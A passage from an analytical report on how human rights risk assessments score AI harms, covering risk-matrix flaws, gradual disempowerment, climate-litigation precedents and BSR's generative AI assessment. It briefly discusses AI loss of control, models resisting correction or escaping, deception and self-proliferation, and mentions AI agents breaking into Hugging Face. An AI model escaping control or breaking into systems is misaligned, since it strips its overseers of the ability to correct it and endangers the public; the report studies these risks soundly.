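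This makes the score nearly useless for tracking progress on a catastrophic risk. A developer could cut the chance of a disaster a thousandfold, from 9% to 0.009%, without changing the score. The sample criteria also don't specify the period the probability covers, so a risk of 2% a year could go in the lowest band if measured over one year, or in the next band up if measured over ten.

### Ranks treated as quantities

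*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains that the arithmetic goes wrong because an ordinal scale gives an order but not distances. Places in a race, for example, don't show how far apart the runners finished. The levels in BSR's table are in order, but that doesn't make a level 4 harm twice as grave as a level 2 harm. Krisper points out that nobody would try to multiply the words "high" and "moderate", yet multiplying them seems plausible once they are replaced with 3 and 2.

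The numbers are arbitrary, and relabeling the levels from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 changes the scores even though every harm stays at the same level. The deepfakes now score 9.3 when multiplied and the biased hiring 6.7, but the pandemic scores zero because its likelihood is now labeled 0. Extinction would also score zero at any probability up to 10%.

Krisper also cites research showing that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale. The *Journal of Petroleum Technology* includes this centring bias among the known deficiencies of risk matrices. If a cautious assessor moves every 5 in the example down to 4 and every 1 up to 2, the pandemic and the deepfakes tie with a total of 14 across all four scores. Catastrophes are by nature at the ends of the scale, so an assessor who avoids extremes will misjudge them more than anything else on the list.

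### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Other industries have argued about this for years. A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a priority, such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), an influential critique, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. The remaining pairs include hazards of very different sizes that get the same rating, which Cox called range compression. Users may also disagree about which cell a hazard belongs in.

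The most serious charge concerns hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. Cox showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for these hazards, meaning that it does worse than choosing at random. Suppose severity and frequency are measured from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard is a high risk if both are high, a medium risk if one is, and a low risk if neither is. Suppose also that frequency is always 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.7 then has frequency 0.05, so its true risk (severity times frequency) is 0.035, and the grid rates it medium. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and a true risk of 0.14, four times as large, but the grid rates it low. Every low-rated risk in this example is larger than every medium-rated one, so choosing at random would give better results.

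More severe AI harms tend to be rarer. The ones that happen every day are much less severe than a pandemic or a permanent loss of control. This pattern is common in any field where people have already dealt with the worst of the frequent dangers, because most of the very severe hazards that remain are rare.

Not all of Cox's criticism applies to human rights scoring. Cox calls a ranking wrong when it departs from the order of expected harm, which is severity multiplied by frequency. A defender of the severity-first rule would reply that the hazard with severity 0.7 should rank above the one with severity 0.4, even if its expected harm is lower. The objection that matrices reverse the true order therefore depends on accepting the expected-harm rule. Range compression is a problem under either rule, because ranking by severity alone still requires a scale that gives extinction and twelve cases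 of blindness different scores.

Risk matrices sometimes underrate small, frequent harms instead of rare disasters, as in an example that Krisper repeats from Cox. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. A matrix from an American military standard rates the first leak as a medium hazard and the second as high, but over a week the first adds up to 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

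### A test with infected blood

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread, using Canadian estimates of how common each one was. The estimates ranged from less than one in a million to nine in ten. The more dangerous infections were generally rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, so the data met the conditions for Cox's worst case.

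The matrix did better than Cox's argument might suggest. It put the infections in the right categories relative to each other, and Vatanpour and colleagues produced a wrong order only after adding invented infections that fitted the same general pattern. But the real data clearly showed range compression, as the lowest category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that people should keep using matrices, which help staff discuss what might go wrong, but should use them to inform decisions rather than make them.

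Their results also depend heavily on the severity numbers. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and TT virus, a common infection not known to cause any disease, a severity of 10. Multiplying by frequency made TT virus thirty times as great a risk as HIV. If they had given TT virus a severity of 0.1, HIV would have ranked higher. A "true" risk calculated this way is only as good as the judgement that one harm is 10,000 times worse than another. A developer comparing a death with a sexual deepfake would have to make a similar judgement with less medical evidence.

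Weather forecasters have kept trying to improve risk matrices. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a framework for hazard warnings that addresses both perverse results and the lack of objective ways to evaluate warnings. Forecasters can compare a season's warnings with the storms that followed, but AI developers can't do this for catastrophes.

### Bands that go up in powers of ten

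The simplest fix is to make each band ten times as wide as the one below it. A company would then have separate likelihood bands for 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and so on. Krisper notes that covering a range from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1 would take 1,000 equal levels, but a logarithmic scale needs only four.

Using logarithmic scales for both severity and likelihood also makes it valid to add the scores, because adding exponents multiplies the underlying numbers. For a 1 in 100 chance of 20 million deaths, severity scores 7.3, because 20 million is about 10 to the power 7.3, and likelihood scores −2. The sum is 5.3, and 10 to the power 5.3 is roughly 200,000, the expected number of deaths. Extinction scores 6.9 at a likelihood of 1 in 1,000 and 2.9 at 1 in 10 million. A faulty medical chatbot that is certain to kill 1,000 people scores 3, just above the less likely extinction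 risk. The scores rank these risks in the same order as the expected-harm rule.

Anyone who adds logarithmic scores has therefore adopted that rule, perhaps without noticing. A company that prefers to rank by severity first could still use the logarithmic scale for scope alone, which would give different scores to harms affecting twelve people, twenty million people, and everyone. It would then have no reason to add likelihood to the score.

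Carmakers already score hazards in a similar way. Under the safety standard ISO 26262, engineers rank a hazard's severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how easily they can control it, then add the ranks to determine how strict the safety requirements must be. Krisper complains that the boundaries between ranks are vague. For example, a situation that arises "a few times a year" gets a lower exposure rank than one that arises once a month or more, with no exact line between them. Dropping from the strictest class of requirements to the next can halve the cost of development, so engineers have a strong incentive to argue for the lower rank. An AI developer would have the same incentive if a lower band allowed it to release a model sooner.

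Better bands also can't make up for missing evidence. The thousandfold disagreement over the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic spans three bands. Vatanpour and colleagues used logarithmic scales for both frequency and severity, but one category still covered a thousandfold range because the matrix reduced its results to a few colours.

### A separate tier for catastrophes

Another fix is to assess catastrophes separately from the general list. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to bring catastrophes into ordinary risk assessment. It was for users of the AI risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, which had said it needed practical advice on catastrophic risks.

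They added a list of factors that could lead to catastrophe for society to the "high" level of an existing NIST scale for the magnitude of impacts, rather than creating a new tier. The factors include failures that hit several essential services together, AI that improves its own successors, and goals that developers have specified badly. In the underlying scale, a "high" impact is one severe or catastrophic effect, and a "very high" impact is more than one. A single death qualifies as high, and the collapse of a society might receive the same rating if the assessor counts it as one effect.

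Barrett and colleagues' scale also puts major financial loss to the organisation at the same level as loss of life. A human rights assessment would have to remove financial loss to the organisation from the scale.

The list of factors is more useful than the levels. An assessor who can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe can still check whether a model can improve AI software, or whether hospitals and power companies both depend on it. Barrett and colleagues make two other recommendations that would help a developer without a score. They advise against ignoring a scenario merely because nobody can yet measure its probability or consequences, and they suggest deciding in advance which events should prompt a new assessment, such as finding that a safeguard doesn't work.

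A separate tier with its own scale for catastrophic harms would let a company compare extinction with a pandemic without having to fit deepfakes on the same scale. The company would have to define what belongs in the tier, and a threshold based only on deaths would exclude a permanent loss of control in which nobody died. It would still have to divide its staff and money between the tier and its other risks, and scores on different scales wouldn't help it decide how.

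### Ranges instead of points

Krisper would replace risk matrices entirely with Monte Carlo simulation. Assessors estimate a plausible range for each quantity, and a computer draws values from those ranges thousands of times to produce a curve showing how often losses exceed each size. The company compares this curve with the losses it is prepared to tolerate, for example a 10% chance of losing one sum and a 1% chance of losing a larger one.

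The annual chance of a pandemic from a biological attack depends on three guesses about how likely it is that a competent group tries, that a model's help makes the difference, and that the attack succeeds. Together, they put the chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. If the pandemic would kill twenty million people, the expected deaths are between 200 and 200,000. If the guesses are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 12,000. In about 94% of random draws from these ranges, the pandemic has more expected deaths than the chatbot that is certain to kill 1,000 people.

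A developer learns much more from this simulation than from a likelihood score of 1. It can see which guess to investigate first, and that the order is fairly secure given the guesses, since only a combination of low values would reverse it. But the ranges are invented, so the 94% reflects those assumptions rather than measured risks. Someone who thought the true chance of a competent attempt might be 1 in 10,000 would start with a wider range and get a different answer. The simulation also counts only deaths, so it can't rank the deepfakes or the biased hiring.

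BSR doubts that assessors can go very far in quantifying risks. It describes human rights assessment as more of an art than a science, says that calculating a probability can be impossible, and accepts that the method doesn't always suit decisions that require numbers. This view is hard to dispute for loss of control but too pessimistic for deepfakes, which a developer can count.

The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method stays closer to BSR's approach, with assessors considering scale, scope, reversibility and probability. A government or company that turned those into numbers would face the same choice of formula. The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA in November 2024 as non-binding guidance for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors first study the system and its context, then consult the people it may affect,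 assess the risks and write a plan for reducing them. HUDERIA's main advantage for catastrophic risk is that it also covers democracy, since a loss of political control damages democracy even when it is hard to say whose rights it violates.

### Scores and judgement

BSR has a more modest remedy. It says that quantitative data "should not constrain the professional judgment of the analysis". A general-purpose chatbot has so many uses in so many places that its assessors may be able to consider severity and likelihood only at a high level. An experienced assessor who saw a pandemic given the same score as a mistake about library opening hours would presumably disregard the scores.

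Overriding a salience score by judgement works as long as the assessor is there to explain it. Once the scores are in the company's general risk system, a manager may see only the number and not the argument behind it. Judgement can also be wrong, and an assessor who overrides the score for one catastrophe should be able to say why another catastrophe's score should stand. Writing down the reason for each override would at least let others challenge it.

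A company could also leave the scores uncombined. It could show scope as a number of people, describe the gravity of the harm and the prospects for remedy in words, and give a range for the probability. Some harms would still be plainly worse than others on every count. For the rest, such as a near-certain deepfake and an improbable pandemic, managers would have the harder task of choosing between them openly and giving their reasons.

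## Harms to whole societies and harms that build up

The harms in the scoring examples all fall on individuals, even when two billion are affected. An assessor can count the people a virus infects or a hiring model rejects, and judge how badly each is harmed. Some of the harms people fear from AI can't be divided up this way. A country might lose any shared sense of which news is true. A few companies might end up with more power than most governments, or most paid work might disappear. People might gradually lose their influence over how their societies run, without anyone deciding to take it from them. It is hard to identify the victim of such a harm, when it happened, or which company caused it.

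### Systemic, cumulative and collective harm

Discussions of these harms often merge three different ideas. Systemic harm spreads through connected systems. Cumulative harm grows through the repetition or combination of smaller effects. Collective harm falls on a group as such, and not only on its members one by one. (The European Union's AI rules use "systemic risk" more broadly, for large-scale risks from the most capable models.)

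A harm can be any one of these without being the others. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted the airlines, hospitals and banks that relied on them. The harm was systemic but came from a single mistake, so it wasn't cumulative. Smoking is cumulative, since one cigarette does almost nothing and forty years of them can kill, but most of the damage is to the smoker. In 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia that people had used for 46,000 years. The blast injured nobody, but the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura suffered a loss as a people, which adding up each member's distress would not properly describe.

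The severity criteria work best for systemic harm. A company has to trace the damage further, counting the patient whose operation the hospital cancelled as well as the hospital, but it is still counting people. For cumulative harm, such as the harm from smoking, the result depends on whether the assessor judges one cigarette or all of them. The criteria fit collective harm worst, because scale and scope both start from individuals.

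Voting shows how wide the gap can be between the harm to each person and the harm to a society. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If elections stopped deciding anything, each voter would lose almost no personal influence over who governs, but the country would lose self-government. Taking away someone's vote is still a grave wrong to that person, as a human rights lawyer could fairly object, however small the vote's chance of being decisive. But the gravity of that wrong depends on what voters can do together, which an assessor who looks at one person's circumstances can easily miss.

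### Stereotyped images

BSR's guidance on generative AI covers cumulative impacts. In its main example, an image generator reproduces a harmful gender stereotype. One such picture does little harm, but if the generator produces them consistently, more people see them more often, which could eventually contribute to a rise in gender-based violence.

Repetition raises the scale of this harm as well as its scope. A single image may only irritate the people who see it, but a stream of such images can contribute to assaults on women, which are a different kind of harm from irritation, however many viewers are irritated. An assessor who scored one image and multiplied by the number of viewers would find a minor harm to many people and miss the violence. It makes more sense to assess the whole stream as one impact, since one correction would fix all the images. Evidence of that impact is harder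 to find, though, because violence has many causes and people see the generator's images alongside advertising, films and the output of rival products.

Harm can also build up when harmless pieces are combined, even with little or no repetition. In another of BSR's examples, a user asks a chatbot for several pieces of code, each harmless alone, and assembles them into a malicious program on a separate coding platform. A filter that checks one request at a time will pass every piece. BSR advises companies to anticipate how their products will interact with everyone else's, which is sensible, but it is unclear how far they should take this.

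### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies the idea of accumulation to the worst outcomes, human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. Under what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, an extremely capable AI system causes the catastrophe abruptly. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken societies until an event they would once have survived makes them collapse.

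Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made reasoned public debate almost impossible, and governments watch nearly everyone. None of this is an existential catastrophe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy at home to cooperate.

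If something like this is possible, a developer that ranks collapse first and surveillance tenth may have separated an outcome from one of its causes. For this reason, Kasirzadeh argues against treating social and existential risks as separate subjects.

One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before without destroying humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and gives the Covid pandemic as an example of a local crisis that went global. The virus reached nearly every country within months, but global connections also helped scientists share its genome within weeks and companies ship vaccines around the world. The hypothesis holds only if the damage spread by these connections outweighs the help.

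Kasirzadeh treats the model's complexity as a reason for better monitoring, though critics could also say that it stops the model from predicting anything. Separate bodies would each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks that spread between banks. No developer could do this alone, because each sees mainly its own users.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's scenario still ends in a sudden catastrophe, but in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process that needs no triggering event. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems depend on human work. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated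 and productive.

If AI systems do most of the work and the policing, and produce most of the taxable profit, states no longer depend on their citizens for these things. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens. Competition drives the change, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back falls behind its rivals. This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

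Kulveit and colleagues think many remedies are flawed because they protect people's influence over one system by relying more heavily on another that is under the same pressure. For example, if governments paid an income to people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

They distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, from relative disempowerment, in which people may stay comfortable or even get richer while machines make a growing share of the decisions. The absolute version is severe on any reading of the Guiding Principles. The relative version is as hard to rate as a comfortable loss of control, since every usual measure of welfare might be improving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for calling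 disempowerment permanent, requiring that people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave out most of how societies respond to threats. In their accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse, and nobody organises or wins an election on a promise to stop the process. Jedlička uses the history of weapons to argue that inventors make new things possible, but people still decide whether to use them. On this view, a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely, and bitter social conflict is more plausible, possibly well before AI is capable enough to displace everyone.

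This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is the default outcome, but a weaker reason to leave it off a list of human rights risks, because a harm only has to be foreseeable to belong there. Kulveit and colleagues also offer a partial answer, which is that AI-run surveillance and policing could make protest ineffective. People would then have to resist before they had lost much. The conflict that Jedlička expects would itself do plenty of harm to people's rights.

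Direct evidence is limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might be weakening users' judgement. In some, Claude wrote complete scripts for personal decisions and the users seemed to follow them word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, though the potential for such harm rose over time in data from user feedback, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of severe cases in that time. But letting a chatbot write a break-up message doesn't reduce a person's say in how their country is run, so the study measures at most an early part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

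### When the severity test would raise an alarm

Suppose a process like this is under way and a developer assesses its impacts every year. According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers have received around 60% of American national income for over a century. Suppose AI reduces that share, used here as a rough measure of people's economic influence, by two percentage points a year.

An assessor who compares each year with the one before will always find a small change that affects nearly everyone and looks reversible. After thirty years the share would be zero, and no assessment would have recorded an emergency. Comparing each year with a fixed starting point is better because it would show a fall of a third after ten years, which somebody would presumably notice.

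Now suppose people can reverse the trend while the share is above 30%, but have too little bargaining power to do so below that. The share reaches 30% in year 15. The harm that has already occurred becomes irremediable only then, so an assessor who waits for that criterion will give a warning when nobody can act on it. Principle 24 allows earlier action because it also gives priority to impacts that delay would make irremediable. If an effective law takes five years to pass and enforce, work on it has to start by year 10.

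Nobody knows where the threshold is. Kasirzadeh leaves the question to other work, and Kulveit and colleagues list it as an open research problem. If the point of no return could be anywhere between 50% and 20%, the last safe year to start could be any time from now to year 15. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns of the same problem in armed forces, where small losses of human control might go unnoticed until commanders have given up their authority.

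The developer could instead treat the end of the process as a potential impact from the start. Permanent disempowerment is extremely severe, so the severity-first rule would immediately put it near the top of the list. A company using this test therefore identifies the problem either very late or immediately, depending on whether it assesses each step or the outcome the steps might lead to. Assessing the outcome seems right, since the Guiding Principles cover potential impacts. But the outcome's severity is the same every year, so the developer can't use it to tell whether things are getting worse.

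It would need other measurements for that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates how much influence people have now from the chance that they will lose it permanently, which can be high even while people still seem to have plenty of influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much popular culture people still produce, and how complex legislation has become (as a sign of whether citizens can understand it). A developer could choose in advance the level that would prompt a new assessment, though it would have to get most of the figures from others.

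### Whether individual rights are enough

In its guide, BSR concedes that human rights assessment may handle these harms badly, because a framework focused mainly on the rights of individuals may not allow sufficient assessment of "higher-level societal impacts". Yet BSR also lists as a benefit that talking to affected people keeps assessors away from "more nebulous high-level impacts". Both remarks are fair. Having to identify who was hurt, and how, discourages vague claims about the future of democracy, but it also makes assessors less likely to notice real damage to democracy.

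The best reply starts from BSR's own view that the vast majority of impacts on people and society are also human rights impacts. Any harm to a society eventually reaches its members, and existing rights cover much of it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that international law and the laws of most states already entitle people to government protection from catastrophic AI harm. That entitlement binds states, and the separate corporate responsibility covers the same rights.

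The reply is stronger than critics might expect when the harm is a loss of political influence. In 1996 the Human Rights Committee said that, where citizens govern through representatives, the right to take part in public affairs implies that those representatives really exercise governmental power and answer to voters for how they use it. A country that held regular elections while AI systems made the important decisions would fail that test, even if voting was free and the votes were counted honestly.

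The right to self-determination belongs to peoples rather than individuals. It is in the first article of both main human rights covenants, whose rights the Guiding Principles say companies should respect. BSR's summary list for AI assessors includes political participation but not self-determination. A group's right is also difficult to enforce. When the Lubicon Lake Band, an Indigenous community in Canada, complained that oil and gas development was destroying its way of life, the Human Rights Committee decided in 1990 that it could not hear a self-determination claim under a procedure for individuals. It instead treated the harm as harm to individuals, and found that Canada had violated the right of members of a minority to enjoy their own culture.

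Human rights law covers the other social harms less well. Mass unemployment engages the rights to work, to social security and to an adequate standard of living, but none of these guarantees anyone a particular job, and a well-funded welfare state might satisfy the last two. The rights of access to information and freedom of thought cover part of what people mean by the erosion of shared knowledge. But there is no right to live among people who agree on basic facts, and someone with excellent access to information may still live in a country that can't agree on who won an election. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full study behind the MIT survey of 272 experts, defines power centralization partly by unfairly shared benefits and growing inequality. Human rights law forbids discrimination, but it doesn't limit how rich or powerful a company can become.

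Human rights can help identify most of these harms, but they are less useful for measuring them or deciding how much of a shared harm to attribute to one company.

### The climate precedent

Climate change raised the same problems first. No single company causes it, the damage comes decades later, and everyone suffers some of it. The Guiding Principles don't mention climate change, but the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Climate Change and the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2023) says they cover it because it affects rights such as life, food, health and water. It says companies should judge climate impacts by the usual three severity criteria and identify all their emissions, including those from the use of their products. UNDP's *Human Rights Due Diligence and the Environment (HRDD+E)* (2023), a draft guide for companies, relies partly on the UN General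 Assembly's 2022 recognition of a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment.

On 25 June 2026 the Paris Judicial Court ruled against the oil company TotalEnergies under France's 2017 Duty of Vigilance Law, which makes large companies publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm to human rights and the environment. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *TotalEnergies* (2026) describes the decision as the first to confirm that climate risk falls within corporate human rights due diligence.

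TotalEnergies had argued that its customers were responsible for the emissions from burning its oil and gas, known as Scope 3 emissions (a term unrelated to scope as a severity criterion). The court held that the company had leverage over these emissions and ordered it to revise its plan within six months to cover them, according to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026). Notre Affaire à Tous (2026), a campaign group and one of the claimants, estimates that the company accounts for nearly 1% of global emissions. Under the ruling, then, a company can have a duty to address a shared harm even if others cause about 99% of it.

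The judges were cautious about the remedy. They did not make TotalEnergies directly liable for what its customers do, according to Euronews' *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions* (2026). They also did not order the company to stop drilling or to cut production by any percentage, according to Verfassungsblog. TotalEnergies has appealed.

A Dutch case shows why it is difficult to set a percentage for one company. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. An appeal court overturned that order in 2024, although LSE points out that it still found a duty to reduce emissions, including those of customers. The judges accepted that the world needed a 45% cut, but they couldn't derive Shell's share from an "average for all sectors and for all places in the world", as Mondaq quotes the ruling. Shell argues that lawmakers,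 not courts, should set such limits, according to Insurance Journal's report from the Supreme Court hearing in May, *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). The claimants expect a decision in the first half of 2027, according to Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026).

Governments can also close this route. Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy* mentions that New Zealand's government has decided to pass a law barring claims against companies for climate damage before the courts could try one.

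### Where AI differs from emissions

The precedent helps answer the claim that a harm is too widely shared to be any one company's responsibility, but it helps much less with measurement. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so anyone can estimate TotalEnergies' share by dividing its 376 million tonnes by the world total. Lost influence and damaged public knowledge have no such unit. An hour with a chatbot might teach someone enough law to challenge their landlord, or it might replace an hour of thinking for themselves, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that telling useful help from harmful displacement is an unsolved problem.

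The climate cases also rest on an international agreement and on observed warming. Governments agreed at Paris to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, and scientists have estimated how fast emissions must fall to do so. Nobody has agreed on how much human influence a society can safely give up. If judges could not turn a global climate target into a duty for Shell, they would have even less to base a ruling on in a case about gradual disempowerment. At most they might order a developer to assess the risk and publish a plan.

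In some ways, though, the case for responsibility is stronger with AI. An oil company can't change petrol after selling it, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can study how people use it and quickly change its behaviour for everyone. A handful of companies also build most frontier models, so each one's share is likely to be well above 1%. According to Debevoise, the Paris court used TotalEnergies' own disclosures as evidence that the company could manage its customers' emissions. By the same reasoning, a developer whose users' conversations supplied the data for a study like *Who's in Charge?* could hardly claim that nobody can monitor such effects.

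A developer still can't solve the problem alone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent and no defining event, and concludes that much of the work must happen downstream, in how societies adopt AI and whether they meet people's economic needs. A developer can't set unemployment benefits, but it can avoid lobbying against the taxes that would pay for them. The UN Working Group similarly asks companies to act together on climate change and not to seek undue influence over the rules.

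### Consulting everyone, including people not yet born

Under Principle 18, a company should consult the people it might harm. UNDP's draft describes effective two-way consultation with all of them. This is reasonable for a village beside a mine but impractical for a harm that could affect all eight billion people in the world.

BSR suggests that developers might reach users through their existing research on how people use a product. Users are a poor sample for social harms because they exclude everyone who doesn't use the product but has to live in a society that does. Users may also like the thing that harms them. *Who's in Charge?* found that people gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to weaken their judgement, so a developer that relied on ratings would conclude that it was doing well.

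A random sample of the public is more promising. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The exercise showed that ordinary people can give usable answers to such questions. But all the participants lived in one country, and they discussed how a chatbot should behave, not whether anyone should build more powerful ones. A company could ask similar groups in several countries whether more powerful chatbots should be built, after they hear from experts who disagree.

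Even people in a perfect sample would disagree. Someone with an incurable disease may accept more risk for faster progress than someone about to lose their job. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Case analysis*, the claimants in the climate case against Shell represented the collective interest of current and future Dutch residents. The district court would not let them represent the whole world's population, because the effects of climate change will vary too much from place to place. A developer that consults on behalf of humanity has the same difficulty, and would do better to report who disagreed and why than to announce a consensus.

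People not yet born can't answer at all. *The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* are the fullest attempt to say what anyone owes them. One Ocean Hub's *Considering the Human Rights of Future Generations in Ocean Governance* describes Principle 18 as requiring states to protect future generations against substantial risks from the conduct of businesses. According to FLAC's *Signatories Adopt the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, states should enable future generations to take part, through representatives, in decisions that affect their rights. Businesses must at least respect those rights.

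The Maastricht Principles are not a treaty. Their drafters say the principles both clarify existing law and develop it, so a company could dispute which parts it is already supposed to follow. Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues (2025) have since published a legal commentary of about 250 pages, *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*. The principles also make participation mainly a task for states, so a developer has to work out for itself how to consult people who have not been born yet.

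Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews how public bodies take later generations into account and can make recommendations to those bodies but can't overrule them. A developer could give someone outside the company a similar role in its human rights assessments, with access to the evidence and the right to publish objections. This person would have to guess what later generations would want. Those generations would almost certainly want to be able to undo decisions others had made for them, which is a reason to give great weight to anything that would make a loss of influence permanent. It is much harder to guess whether they would have wanted AI companies to move more slowly if that meant waiting another ten years for a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

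## What human rights assessments and AI safety frameworks include and leave out

To decide which AI risks matter most, human rights consultants start by asking which of people's rights a product might harm, while safety teams at AI companies start by asking whether a model can do anything that might lead to a disaster. Their lists of risks overlap surprisingly little, and the way salience scores are calculated explains less of this than one might expect.

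### BSR's assessment of generative AI

Companies and consultants had published few human rights assessments of AI in full before BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025). The value chain is everyone who helps bring the technology to its users. BSR divides it into data suppliers, developers of foundation models, developers who build products on those models, organisations that deploy the products, and individual users. OpenAI belongs to the first four groups.

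BSR interviewed people from every part of the chain and consulted academics, technical experts and digital rights groups. It also drew on assessments of particular AI products that it had carried out over the previous two years and not published. It looked for harm to any right in the main UN human rights instruments or the core conventions of the International Labour Organization, and found 18 risks, which it sorted into six categories:

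- **Equality:** stereotyped outputs, misrepresentation of some groups, biased decisions, and poor service for people who speak less common languages or dialects.
- **Access to information:** invented facts, disinformation, and floods of synthetic content.
- **Privacy:** leaked personal data, invasive analysis, and sexual images made without consent.
- **Economic, social and cultural rights:** lost jobs, copied creative work, and cyberattacks.
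- **Bodily integrity:** incitement to violence, help with attacking or harassing someone, and failures of critical systems.
- **Freedom of thought:** weaker critical thinking, and nudging tailored to each user.

For most of these risks, BSR traces how the harm develops along the chain of companies involved. In its example of sexual images of children, a supplier leaves abuse material in a dataset, the model's developer doesn't test it against determined abusers, the maker of the image tool doesn't filter prompts, and the deployer offers no way to report what gets through. Somebody then uses the tool to make images of real children. This analysis is useful because it identifies four companies that could have made the abuse harder.

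BSR calls all six categories especially salient but doesn't rank the 18 risks against each other, and its method would have made that difficult. It judged that the scope of a harm is almost always likely to be very large, because so many people use these products. Scope therefore does little to distinguish the risks. BSR considered scale and remediability only in general terms because they vary so much with the circumstances.

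BSR normally considers how likely an impact is in the near future, but it left likelihood out of its generative AI assessment because it thought this would be less informative for a whole value chain than for a single product. It added that bad actors were certain to try to exploit the technology, that many harmful outputs already existed, and that assessors had to look ahead because generative AI was still at an early stage.

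BSR didn't score likelihood in this assessment, so its method should have left room for improbable catastrophes, yet they are missing. BSR's sample scoring levels put every chance up to 10% in one band, but that can't explain the omission because BSR didn't use likelihood scores here.

### How close BSR comes to catastrophe

In the background chapters, BSR describes the abilities that worry safety researchers. It says that larger models might develop the ability to make and act on long-term plans, to accrue power and resources, or to act without human control, and it lists dangerous capabilities that include deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. But none of the 18 risks in the later tables is a mass-casualty weapon or a loss of control, so BSR never explains whom these abilities might hurt or how.

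Of the risks BSR describes, the closest to an AI system resisting correction is the failure of a critical system. In BSR's example, an electricity company builds a generative model into a control panel, and the model misreads an instruction and causes an outage. BSR also mentions the unintended discharge of weapons. Such failures can be deadly. Texas attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power. But the system in BSR's example has made a mistake that an engineer can correct without the system resisting.

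BSR's tables could quite easily have included a pathogen made with an AI model's help. A supplier could include detailed virology in the training data, a developer could test the model too little, an app maker could remove the model's filters, and a user could ask for help making the pathogen. The harm would go under bodily integrity, where BSR already includes the right to life.

Loss of control fits BSR's approach less well, because it might happen inside a developer's own test environment, with no app maker, customer or outside user involved. BSR expects deployers and users to cause most harms, and thinks foundation model developers are less likely to cause them on their own. It also says that comprehensive mitigation at the foundation model level may be neither possible nor appropriate, because developers can't foresee every use and too many general restrictions would hinder legitimate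 ones. This argument is reasonable for hate speech, which a historian may need to quote, but much less so for a model that might escape before it has any users.

BSR presents its tables as illustrative and finished them 17 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It also tells companies to keep assessing as the technology changes, and an assessor who did so now would find the omission harder to explain.

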